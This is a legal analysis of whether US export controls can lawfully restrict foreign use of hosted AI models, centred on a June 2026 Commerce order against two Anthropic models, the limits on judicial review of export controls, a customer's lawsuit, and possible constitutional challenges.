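Treating service to each new Irish customer as an in-country transfer would not work well either, because the customer, like someone who rents chips remotely, never receives the item. BIS's 2014 advisory opinion on hosted software also counts against treating use as an export.

#### Is it a release inside the United States?

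To restrict access by foreign persons in the United States, the government needs a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay gives the fullest argument that access is not a release. A release must reveal the technology, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The essay concludes that if use is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict it for foreign nationals in the country.

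The essay predicts that Commerce will respond by citing distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. If a competitor can reproduce much of a model's ability by collecting enough answers, using the model might seem close to receiving it.

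The essay replies by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. Engineers can sometimes recover something like source code from object code, yet BIS excludes object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that answering a question likewise should not count as a release merely because the answers could be used for distillation.

This analogy works well for users in the United States but not for customers abroad. BIS treats sending object code out of the country as an export, so the exclusion doesn't establish that foreign customers are free to use a model. Those customers can argue more simply that Anthropic sends them no code at all. Distillation also produces new weights, which may perform much worse than the original. A rule aimed at distillation would more sensibly cover bulk use than individual requests, such as a tourist asking for a restaurant.

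The government could also argue that a customer's password or access key is "access information" under the definition of release in *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*. A person who causes a release by using such information needs the same authorization as someone who exports the technology directly. But BIS uses the term for information that opens encrypted technology or software, such as a decryption key. That would cover a key to Anthropic's stored weights, while a customer's key only lets the customer send questions. Even if a customer's key qualified, the provision would still require a release.

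The essay also suggests that the exclusion for published software might cover Fable 5, because the public could use the model so widely. The exclusion seems unlikely to apply, because Anthropic never let its customers obtain the model or pass it on.

#### Controlling the answers

Rozenshtein suggests how the government could avoid these problems. Commerce could treat some answers as technology in their own right, since the customer plainly receives them. BIS already controls technology for developing "intrusion software", which is designed to defeat a computer's defenses, although it exempts work on disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. If Fable 5 gave a customer in Moscow unpublished instructions for building such software, Anthropic might well have exported technology without a license.

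That theory supports a license requirement for certain answers. To justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would have to argue on what Rozenshtein calls "prophylactic grounds" that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The strength of the filters was in dispute. Anthropic reported that Commerce's own testing center had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

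The legal fit is also poor. Lutnick named the models in his letter but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. A human consultant might also give a foreign client controlled information, but BIS requires a license for sharing it, not for every conversation with the client.

### The best defense of the order

The order is easiest to defend as an emergency measure. Export controls have covered intangible technology for decades (Tech Policy Press, *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*), so they can apply to a model even though it has no physical form. Export lawyer Dilyn Loveless presents the argument that if officials thought a foreign user could unlock dangerous abilities, they could stop the deemed exports at once and settle the technical questions later (*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*). Commerce could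 add that Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so a narrower order would have let some barred users through, and that the department began easing the restrictions within two weeks.

These are reasons to act quickly if the Act applies, but they don't show that it does. Congress already gave BIS a fast procedure by letting it skip public comment and write to a single company, but did not give it a general power to suspend a dangerous service while officials work out whether the service involves an export.

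The defense is much stronger for the weights. If the weights count as technology, Commerce could have required licenses for sending them abroad or giving them to foreign employees without a new theory of what an export is, though it would still have needed a valid ground. A letter limited to weights would not have affected Anthropic's customers. But it would have kept some of the company's researchers from working on the problem that worried the government, as Rozenshtein warned at the time.

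Lutnick dropped this better-supported part early for Mythos 5. His June 26 letter let Anthropic's foreign employees work with that model without a license, while Fable 5 remained under the original requirement. Because the two share an underlying model, an employee could have needed a license to work with weights under the Fable 5 name but not under the Mythos 5 name. This distinction makes little sense as a control on technology, though it would make sense if Commerce was deciding which customers could use which service.

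Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, that BIS was trying to address these two models' offensive abilities and was not claiming power over AI models in general. Officials may have intended that, but they required a license for every use of the models, however harmless, and the same reasoning would cover any hosted product that someone might misuse.

A court that reached the question would probably find that the order exceeded the Act insofar as it covered ordinary use. It might uphold a narrower requirement for transfers of the weights to the countries named in section 744.22. A small further clue is that BIS did not repeat the claim that use is an export in its November chip rule.

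### What Congress asked

On June 18, while both models were still offline, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office. Besides asking about the interagency process and rival models, they wanted to know:

- every legal authority Commerce was relying on, including its general power to notify exporters under section 4813(a)(15)
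- the factual basis for finding a risk of military-intelligence end use, and who had done the technical evaluations
- whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before ordering it to stop
- what standard Commerce would use to lift the requirement or grant a license, and who would decide
- whether other developers had received, or would receive, similar letters

The question about section 4813(a)(15) matters because that paragraph would have let Lutnick avoid section 4817's identification requirement. It would not have solved the main problem, because it too covers only a license "to export".

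Kessler answered a few of the questions when he testified in July. Jayapal raised a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call". He said the order came from an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model.

Members of both parties were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters rather than rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

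### Does the later review of new models rest on the Act?

Ten days before the June 12 letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days early and work with officials to choose trusted partners for the first release. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On June 30, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

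The administration later developed this into a fuller framework, which it had not published as of October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) treats it as licensing in practice.

The arrangement is legally voluntary. The Act lets Commerce license exports, and a developer that tests a model in the United States or releases it to American customers has not exported anything. The President can't use an executive order to require developers to submit models for review unless a statute or the Constitution gives him that power. Commerce could make early testing a condition of an export license under section 4813(a)(5), but only where the developer needs a license. Anthropic's promises were not license conditions, because Commerce removed the license requirement instead of granting a license. Lutnick mentioned the company's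 commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" in his June 26 letter, but breaking that commitment would not violate the Regulations.

The Act still influences whether developers agree. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler did not claim that it could, but according to S&P Global, he replied that BIS has tools to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores the executive order's process, and that companies now know this. The main tool he had used was the June 12 letter. If using a hosted model isn't an export, BIS could lawfully send another such letter to restrict transfers of weights and dealings with foreign military intelligence, but not to restrict a developer's service to ordinary foreign customers. A developer relying on that distinction would have to risk prosecution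 or find a court willing to hear the case first.

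## What courts can review

A developer that believes a license order exceeds the Act has few ways to get a court to decide the question. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review their decisions. Congress exempted almost all export control work from that law. If a developer sues before it faces a penalty, a court may therefore ask only whether Commerce has plainly broken the law, whereas in a penalty case the court may decide for itself whether using a hosted model is an export.

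### What section 4821(a) takes away

Under section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code, "the functions exercised under this subchapter" are not subject to the 1946 law's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The exemption covers a new rule, a refused license, an addition to the Entity List and an is-informed letter alike. A challenger loses several things:

- **Notice and comment.** An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and explain its final decision. BIS can invite comments, as it did on the remote-access rule, but nobody can sue under the 1946 law if it ignores them.
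- **The usual right to sue.** The 1946 law lets people harmed by an agency's action ask a court to review it. It also waives the government's immunity from such suits, so without it a challenger has reason to sue the responsible officials by name.
- **Arbitrary-and-capricious review.** A court normally sets aside a decision if the agency ignored an important issue, contradicted its own evidence or gave no sensible explanation.
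- **Orders to act.** A court can normally compel an agency to make a decision that it has unreasonably delayed.

Suppose BIS refuses a license to send H100s to a hospital in Vietnam because it confused the hospital with a similarly named arms maker. Section 4815 entitles the exporter to reasons, and the exporter can appeal within BIS. But the exporter can't ask a court to overturn the refusal as arbitrary, even if it can prove the mistake.

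Congress made two exceptions, one for civil penalties for violating the export rules and one for civil penalties for joining certain foreign boycotts. The exemption also does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request BIS's records, although the Export Control Reform Act keeps most licensing information confidential.

Repealing section 4821(a) might restore judicial review without restoring notice and comment, because the Administrative Procedure Act has its own rulemaking exemption for "foreign affairs functions". In a March 2025 notice, the State Department declared that all federal control of cross-border trade falls under that exemption. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* expected courts to decide for themselves whether it does. A former official doubted that the notice would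 have much immediate effect on export control rules.

### Where the exemption came from

Congress copied the exemption from section 13(a) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the idea goes back to the export control law of 1949. *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (Cordell, 1990) traces part of the reasoning to a Senate report on the 1949 law. The usual argument for the exemption is that the President can act quickly in foreign affairs, while judges have little expertise in them. Commerce could also argue that without it, the department would spend more time and money defending lawsuits.

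Cordell accepted that courts should stay out of basic foreign policy decisions but thought they could still check whether Commerce had followed the law. The law on weapons exports and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 support that view, because Congress did not include a similar exemption in either, though both concern national security at least as directly.

In a 1984 case, a federal court in Washington State held that it could review Commerce's refusal to let Nuclear Pacific export radiation-shielding windows to nuclear plants in India, because the 1979 act had lapsed and the President was keeping the Regulations in force under the 1977 law. The court also rejected the argument that export controls are too close to foreign policy for judges to consider. On that reasoning, exporters had a better claim to ordinary review for most of the years from 1994 to 2018, when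 the system again depended on the 1977 law, than they have had since Congress passed the Act.

In 1990, Congress tried to give exporters access to judicial review. The House version of the bill would have allowed review of nearly everything except discretionary decisions about what belongs on the control list. President George H. W. Bush pocket-vetoed the final bill after his administration had opposed the House's judicial review provisions.

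More recent criticism has focused on the Entity List. In a law review comment, Moloney (2025) argues that these listings often lack transparency and involve long delays, and that the interagency committee that makes them should give companies factual reasons and cite the parts of the Act it relies on. The committee could do that without a change to section 4821(a), but a company that found the reasons unconvincing would still have trouble getting a court to examine them.

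### Ultra vires review

A company that has not been penalized can still ask for ultra vires review, a court's narrow power to stop an official who acts plainly outside the authority a statute gives. Courts used this power before the Administrative Procedure Act was passed in 1946, and it doesn't depend on that Act.

The leading case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Congress had barred the National Labor Relations Board from putting professional and nonprofessional employees in the same bargaining unit unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board combined them without a vote, and the Supreme Court held that a trial court could set the decision aside because the board had violated a "specific prohibition".

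An exporter won this way in *Dart v. United States* (1988). Commerce accused Dart of sending restricted machinery to Czechoslovakia without a license, and an administrative law judge in the department dismissed the charges. A senior official then reversed the judge, fined Dart $150,000 and took away its export privileges for 15 years. The 1979 act let that official "affirm, modify, or vacate" the judge's decision, but not reverse it. Although Congress had made such decisions final, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the official had exceeded the statute. Cordell warns that such a victory may only send the case back to Commerce, which can reach the same result by a lawful procedure.

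#### FedEx and strict liability

The D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) was the first major test under the 2018 Act. In 2011, BIS had accused FedEx of helping customers make six illegal exports, and the company paid $370,000 to settle. In 2017, BIS accused it of helping with 53 more, mostly because its screening software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched one on the Entity List. FedEx paid $500,000 and agreed to outside audits. It then sued, arguing that Commerce could not penalize a carrier for aiding a violation it didn't know about.

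FedEx had to meet three conditions:

1. Congress has not expressly barred all judicial review.
2. The company has no other procedure for getting its claim reviewed.
3. The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

Commerce conceded the first two requirements because section 4821(a) bars only review under the Administrative Procedure Act. FedEx argued that the third should be easier to meet for the same reason. The court disagreed and held that an ordinary legal error does not meet it. It reasoned that Congress would have achieved little by barring review under that law if companies could get the same review another way.

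FedEx also lost on the merits. Congress required willfulness for criminal penalties but mentioned no mental state for civil aiding and abetting, so Commerce had not violated any clear command. The court added that judges owe the executive branch special deference on national security.

In a footnote, FedEx also tried to avoid section 4821(a) by arguing that an unauthorized act is not a "function" under the Act. The court held that FedEx had raised the point too briefly to preserve it. A developer could argue more fully that Commerce is not exercising a function under the Act when it regulates something that isn't an export. But almost any claim that Commerce exceeded its authority could be framed this way, so accepting the argument would leave little of the exemption.

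#### Changji Esquel and the Entity List

Eleven days later, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labor by Uyghurs and other minorities. Changji denied this and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party while its case continues.

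Changji had a good textual argument. Section 4813(a)(2) ties the Secretary's list to threats such as terrorism and the spread of weapons, and human rights appear in a different paragraph of the Act's statement of policy. But the court ruled against Changji's request, pointing to the catch-all in section 4813(a)(16), which allows other necessary actions unless the law prohibits them. Protecting human rights is one of the Act's purposes, and Congress had not forbidden the Secretary to list companies for violating them.

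The court described the first condition for ultra vires review differently this time, saying that any bar on review must be "implied rather than express". Read literally, that would rule out all ultra vires review under the Act, because section 4821(a) is an express bar. But the court still considered Changji's arguments, so by an express bar it probably meant one that covers every kind of judicial review, as it had in the FedEx case.

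The decision weakens several arguments against BIS's AI controls. The license requirement for data centers that already serve Chinese tenants has little support in the Act's paragraph on licensing. But in an ultra vires suit, BIS could rely on the catch-all in paragraph 16 and ask the challenger to find a provision that forbids the requirement. The Remote Access Security Act would help the challenger even less than in an ordinary case. Changji also relied on a pending bill, and the court held that an unenacted bill can't create a clear legal command.

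The court also doubted that an agency acts ultra vires when it breaks its own regulations. That doubt would help Commerce defend the June 2026 order, because the best objection to the order's military-intelligence ground is that section 744.22(b) covers only "specific" exports, and that word comes from the Regulations, not the Act. Anthropic also would have gained little by showing that Secretary Lutnick gave no adequate reason for the order. When Changji made a similar complaint, the court refused to examine Commerce's factual findings or explanation.

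#### How the Supreme Court narrowed the route

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a landowner challenged a license to store nuclear waste in West Texas. They had not become parties to the licensing case, so the ordinary review statute did not let them sue. They argued that a court could hear their challenge anyway because the commission had no power to issue the license.

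The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) refused, noting that litigants could otherwise use ultra vires review to get around the limits in review statutes. Holland & Knight (2025) explain that the Court had two reasons: an agency must act "entirely in excess" of its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition, and ultra vires review is unavailable if Congress has provided an adequate way to get review or has barred all other review. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* reports that the Court also adopted the D.C. Circuit's description of these claims as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reports that at least two legal experts expect the decision to limit suits against other agencies.

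The demand for a specific prohibition changes little for export controls, because the D.C. Circuit already required one. The point about adequate review may matter more. Commerce could argue that a company already has adequate review because it can violate the rule, receive a civil penalty and appeal. That reading would be harsh, and in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) the Supreme Court refused to make an accounting firm break a rule and risk punishment just to get its challenge heard. A customer or a listed foreign company may also have no penalty to appeal.

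#### Which limits in the Act are clear enough?

A challenger's chances depend less on how badly Commerce has misread the Act than on whether Congress wrote down a prohibition that Commerce has broken. The limits most relevant to AI vary a good deal:

- The ban on license fees is the best candidate because it is express and leaves little discretion, although it may not cover a share of later revenue.
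- The exemption for informational materials also has the right form, since it withholds power over a whole category. But a court would have to decide that a model or its answers clearly belong in that category.
- The identification step in section 4817 is mandatory, but Commerce could claim that the agencies took it in secret, or that its general powers support the same control.
- The "all of the objectives" clause is a limit on paper, but its ten competing goals are too vague to make a violation plain.
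- The definition of an export is the hardest to use. If use of a hosted model is not an export, Commerce had no power to license it, but Congress never wrote that Commerce may not regulate remote use.

A court might strike down an order requiring a license for something that plainly isn't an export because the order is so far outside the Act, even if it violates no separate prohibition. The Supreme Court's 2025 wording makes that difficult because it requires that an order both exceed the agency's power and violate a prohibition.

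### Defending a prosecution

A company charged with a crime can also challenge the control it is accused of violating, but not every part of it. In *United States v. Mandel* (1990), defendants accused of illegal exports wanted government records about why Commerce had put the goods on its control list, hoping to show that the listing was unjustified. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that whether an export would harm national security was a policy question for Congress and the President, and that judges had no standards to apply to it.

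On that reasoning, a trader charged with smuggling H100s to China couldn't defend against the charge by proving that China already had equally good chips. But in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the same court explained that judges could still hear constitutional claims and claims that the Secretary had exceeded the authority Congress delegated. Section 4821(a) does not clearly exclude constitutional claims either.

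A defendant can always argue that the conduct was not the crime charged. If Anthropic had kept serving foreign customers after June 12, prosecutors would have had to prove that it exported something, and the judge would have had to decide what "export" means. In *United States v. Apel* (2014), the Supreme Court said it had never held that the government's reading of a criminal statute deserves deference. Courts also resolve serious doubts about what a criminal law means in the defendant's favor.

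A developer could therefore get a much better hearing on this question in a prosecution than in an ultra vires suit. Few companies would choose to be prosecuted, because their executives could face up to 20 years in prison. An is-informed letter also makes willfulness easier to prove, since the company can't say it was unaware of the requirement. Even its lawyers' sincere belief that the letter is invalid might not protect the company.

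### Appealing a civil penalty

Congress left civil penalties open to ordinary judicial review, so a company can challenge one in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. Under section 4819(c)(2), Commerce must give the company notice and a chance for a formal hearing before imposing a penalty. Civil penalties include fines, license revocations and bans on exporting.

BIS begins a case with a charging letter. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision, and the Under Secretary who heads BIS makes the final one. The company can then ask a court to review whether substantial evidence supports the findings, whether the decision was arbitrary, and whether Commerce read the law correctly. Congress sent these appeals directly to the D.C. Circuit in 1988 but did not do so again in the 2018 Act, so a company would probably start in a federal trial court.

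In such a case, a cloud company could argue that it did not violate the Act because renting out chips isn't an export or an in-country transfer. But it couldn't argue that BIS had to take comments before issuing the rule, because section 4821(a) still removes that duty.

Courts rarely decide these questions, partly because BIS can penalize a company without proving fault. A company that expects to lose on the facts will often settle, and BIS can insist that the company give up its right to judicial review, as FedEx did in both of its settlements.

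BIS can also avoid this kind of review by using measures that are not penalties, such as denying a license or adding a company to the Entity List. BIS has warned data centers with Chinese tenants of "future export restrictions", which a court would review only for plain violations of the Act.

### Does Loper Bright help?

For forty years, under the 1984 decision in *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Court relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". Section 4821(a) removes section 706, among other provisions, from export control cases.

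The decision therefore doesn't directly help a company that brings an ultra vires suit. The D.C. Circuit had already held in 2022 that such a suit faces a harder test than *Chevron*, and ending *Chevron* did not make that test easier. The D.C. Circuit's extra deference on national security also came from older cases about foreign affairs. A challenger could argue that the Supreme Court also relied on the Constitution, including the principle that judges decide what the law means. That argument may persuade a court to read the Act without deferring to Commerce, but the challenger would still have to show a plain violation.

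*Loper Bright* applies when a company appeals a civil penalty, because Congress restored section 706 for those cases. The court must decide for itself what the Act means, though it can give weight to BIS's experience and must respect any discretion Congress clearly gave the Secretary.

The way a case reaches court could therefore decide whether remote use of a model counts as an export:

| Type of case | What the court would ask | Who is likely to benefit |
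|---|---|---|
| Ultra vires suit | Did Commerce plainly exceed the Act and violate a specific prohibition? | Commerce |
| Appeal of a civil penalty | What is the best reading of "export"? | The company |
| Criminal prosecution | Does "export" clearly cover this conduct, and was the violation willful? | The company, at much greater risk |

BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud computing would carry the most weight in an appeal of a penalty. They matter less in an ultra vires suit, because an agency can change its position without violating a clear statutory command.

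### The duty to notify Congress

Section 4821(c) of the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) requires the President to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees in advance of any proposed amendment to the Regulations and explain its purpose. The duty is mandatory because Congress used the word "shall". An exporter might try to overturn a rule such as the November 2026 one by showing that the President did not give this notice.

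An exporter's challenge to a rule for lack of notice to Congress would probably fail. Congress did not provide that a rule is invalid without notice, so the exporter would have trouble finding a specific prohibition that the rule violated. The notice is also meant to benefit the congressional committees, not the exporter. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Hodel* (1988), the D.C. Circuit declined to review whether the Interior Department had properly reported to Congress, reasoning that Congress could judge for itself whether a report was good enough.

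Members of Congress would have difficulty suing too. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members generally can't sue over a loss of power that belongs to Congress as a whole. A suit authorized by the full House would have a better chance. The committees are more likely to hold hearings, demand records or restrict BIS's budget than to sue.

The duty covers only amendments to the Regulations. An is-informed letter doesn't amend them, so the President did not have to tell either committee before Lutnick sent the June 12 letter.

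### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose whose software helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, tried to get a court to review that letter. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, in the federal trial court in Washington on June 23, 2026, while both models were still offline.

Legion alleged that the order exceeded the Act, the 1977 emergency-powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and issue a preliminary injunction. Section 4821(a) was an obvious problem for the claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. The 1977 law was also an awkward basis for a challenge because Lutnick had not used it, but the Act borrows that law's exemption for informational materials.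 Legion raised the exemption in five paragraphs of its complaint, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable.

TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no control number covers access to cloud-hosted models. That was true but unlikely to win the case, because section 744.22(b) also covers items without their own control number. The Act's definition of an export gave Legion a stronger argument, but ultra vires review requires a specific prohibition, and the definition is hard to read as one.

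#### Could Legion sue?

A plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Legion could easily describe its injury because it had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building its product on it. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a small AI company can quickly fall behind if it stops developing its product.

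Causation was harder to show, because Commerce's order was directed at Anthropic, which was not a party to the suit. Legion argued in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed the government. That was right for the Canadian developers, whom the order covered. But the order did not strictly require Anthropic to cut off Legion's American employees, who lost access because Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough. The Supreme Court held in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about the census, that a plaintiff can rely on a third party's predictable reaction to show causation. Legion said BIS had given Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, and it was predictable that a company with so little time would shut off everyone.

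A court could also have remedied the harm, so Legion probably had standing. Because Anthropic had publicly objected to the order and wanted to restore access, it would almost certainly have done so if a judge had set the order aside.

#### How the case ended

Legion dropped its suit after international access to the models returned, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

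The withdrawal did not necessarily end the legal dispute. A court normally dismisses a case as moot once the challenged order is gone, but not always. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off its No Fly List and promised not to put him back on based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't do the same thing again.

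Legion could have made a similar argument, since Lutnick withdrew the order without admitting error and Under Secretary Kessler later told Congress that BIS still had tools to restrict a model. But Legion had little to gain from paying for the case, because its access had returned and an ultra vires suit would not have compensated it for the lost weeks. A company that voluntarily drops a first suit can usually file again, so Legion may be able to return to court if Commerce issues another such order.

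### Three possible challengers

Nvidia, cloud companies and foreign users would face these limits in different ways.

#### A chip maker

Suppose BIS sends Nvidia another letter like the one on the H20, requiring a license for a chip that falls below every published threshold. Nvidia would have standing because the letter is addressed to it. It could argue in an ultra vires suit that section 4813(a)(15) covers only notices about exports, while its chips go to China directly from Taiwan. Commerce would reply that its general licensing power and the catch-all in paragraph 16 supply any authority that paragraph 15 lacks, and Commerce would probably win.

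If Nvidia applied for a license to export chips and BIS refused, Nvidia would have no ordinary appeal to a court. It could get a fuller hearing by shipping the chips without a license and appealing the penalty. But the maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction, so a $100 million shipment could bring a $200 million fine, and Nvidia could also face prosecution or a ban on exports.

Nvidia would have its strongest claim if BIS refused to consider an application until the company agreed to hand over a share of its sales, because it could then point to the express ban on fees. Nvidia has shown little interest in bringing that claim, since it wants the licenses. A challenge to the import duty on the H200 would go to a different court, the Court of International Trade, because the duty rests on a trade law outside section 4821(a). Courts review a President's tariff decisions narrowly too.

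#### A cloud company

Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian data center that has rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company since 2025 would need a license by February 17, 2027, to continue. Being foreign wouldn't bar the data center from suing, since the D.C. Circuit heard Changji's claims without suggesting that a Chinese company couldn't bring them.

If the company sues before the deadline, it will have to show that the Act plainly forbids the requirement, and it is unlikely to succeed under *Changji Esquel*. If it keeps serving the tenant and BIS fines it, it can ask a court for the best reading of "in-country transfer". It would have a good case, because neither the chips' use nor their user has changed.

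BIS may never give the data center that opportunity. The agency could instead refuse to license the data center's next order of B200s or add the company to the Entity List. Either action could cost the company more than a fine, and the company could challenge either one only through an ultra vires suit. A cloud company would have the best chance in court if BIS tried to penalize it for renting out chips before the rule existed, because it could then use BIS's own advisory opinions in an ordinary appeal.

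#### A foreign user

The June order also cut off the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web. A foreign user in that position has the fewest ways to challenge the order. It has not exported anything, so BIS has no reason to impose a penalty that it could appeal. It also can't contest the order as a defendant, because the government would bring any prosecution against the developer.

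That leaves an ultra vires suit. A paying customer in Toronto could probably establish standing as Legion did, by showing that the order forced Anthropic to cut off its access. The customer would then have to identify a specific prohibition that the order violated, most likely the exemption for informational materials. If Commerce had again relied on section 4817, the customer could also argue that the agencies never identified the model as an emerging technology, although it might be unable to find out whether they had.

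An order could also end before the courts decided a customer's challenge to it. The appeals court took more than eight months to decide Changji's appeal after the trial court refused an injunction, while the order on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days. The customer would need emergency relief, and to get it, would have to show at the start that it was likely to prove a plain violation of the Act.

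## Constitutional challenges to export controls on AI

A company that can't get a court to correct an ordinary legal error by BIS can usually still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution. It could argue that Congress never clearly gave Commerce such broad power, that Congress delegated too much of its own power, or that a license requirement for a model restricts speech. The speech argument has the best chance against controls on AI, although it is much stronger for some ways of distributing a model than for others.

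### Why courts can hear constitutional claims

*Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned an employee whom the CIA fired after he told the agency he was gay. Congress had let the agency's director dismiss any employee whenever he thought it advisable. The Supreme Court held that this ruled out ordinary judicial review of the decision, but it let the employee argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution. The Court explained that Congress must make its intention clear if it wants to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims, because such a law would itself raise a serious constitutional question.

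Section 4821(a) of the Export Control Reform Act exempts functions exercised under the Act from parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, but it does not expressly bar constitutional claims. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit interpreted a similar provision in the 1979 export law to allow such claims. The court also let the defendant raise his claim without first taking it to the Commerce Department, because an agency cannot strike down the statute it administers.

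A company can't avoid the bar just by calling a statutory argument constitutional. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that an official who exceeds a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. The major questions doctrine draws on the separation of powers, but courts use it to decide what a statute means. A company that relies on it before facing a penalty would therefore probably still have to show the plain violation that ultra vires review requires.

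Cordell expected constitutional claims against export controls to be rare because nobody has a general constitutional right to trade abroad. That prediction is fair for chips. Models are different because they produce text, and some people consider the models themselves a form of expression.

### Did Congress clearly authorize it?

In 2022, the Supreme Court used the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress, to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from forcing a nationwide shift away from coal. In 2023, it used the doctrine to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. The government's reading of the statute was plausible in both cases, but the Court doubted that Congress would have granted so much power in such general terms.

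#### The tariff decision

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the 1977 emergency-powers law does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the law, which lets a President "regulate" imports and exports. The Court reasoned that the law does not mention tariffs or duties, and that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The majority added that the government's reading would make the law partly unconstitutional, because it would also let the President tax exports.

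According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine in the tariff case. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

The justices also disagreed about how the doctrine applies to foreign affairs. Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied it to a foreign affairs statute, and that Congress often gives the President broad discretion in such statutes on purpose. Roberts refused to make an exception for tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. He left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs. Gorsuch thought the doctrine might apply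 less strongly where the President has some constitutional authority of his own, such as command of the armed forces.

Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who did not rely on it. He called the issue "at least an open question". A company challenging an export control therefore can't assume that the doctrine applies.

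Justice Gorsuch's approach would help a company challenging the controls more than Justice Kavanaugh's would. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Gorsuch quoted a scholar's view that the President has no independent power to regulate it directly. The government could reply that keeping advanced chips from a hostile army is also part of the President's military role. That argument is stronger for a shipment to a Chinese defense laboratory than for one to a Swiss hospital.

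#### Chips and hosted models compared

Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both used four clues to judge whether Congress had been clear enough. They point in different directions for the worldwide chip limits of January 2025 and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models:

| Clue | Worldwide chip allocation | Licensing foreign use of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the power new? | Worldwide licensing is old, but national caps on computing power were new. | Commerce first used it in June 2026. |
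| How did officials read the law before? | They had long required licenses for exports to friendly countries. | BIS had advised that selling computing power or use of hosted software was not an export. |
| Does the power match the agency's expertise? | Yes for licensing, less so for dividing up the world's computing power. | Partly. BIS knows exports, but another Commerce office tests models. |
| How direct is the wording? | Congress expressly allowed licenses for exports. | Congress did not mention access or services. |

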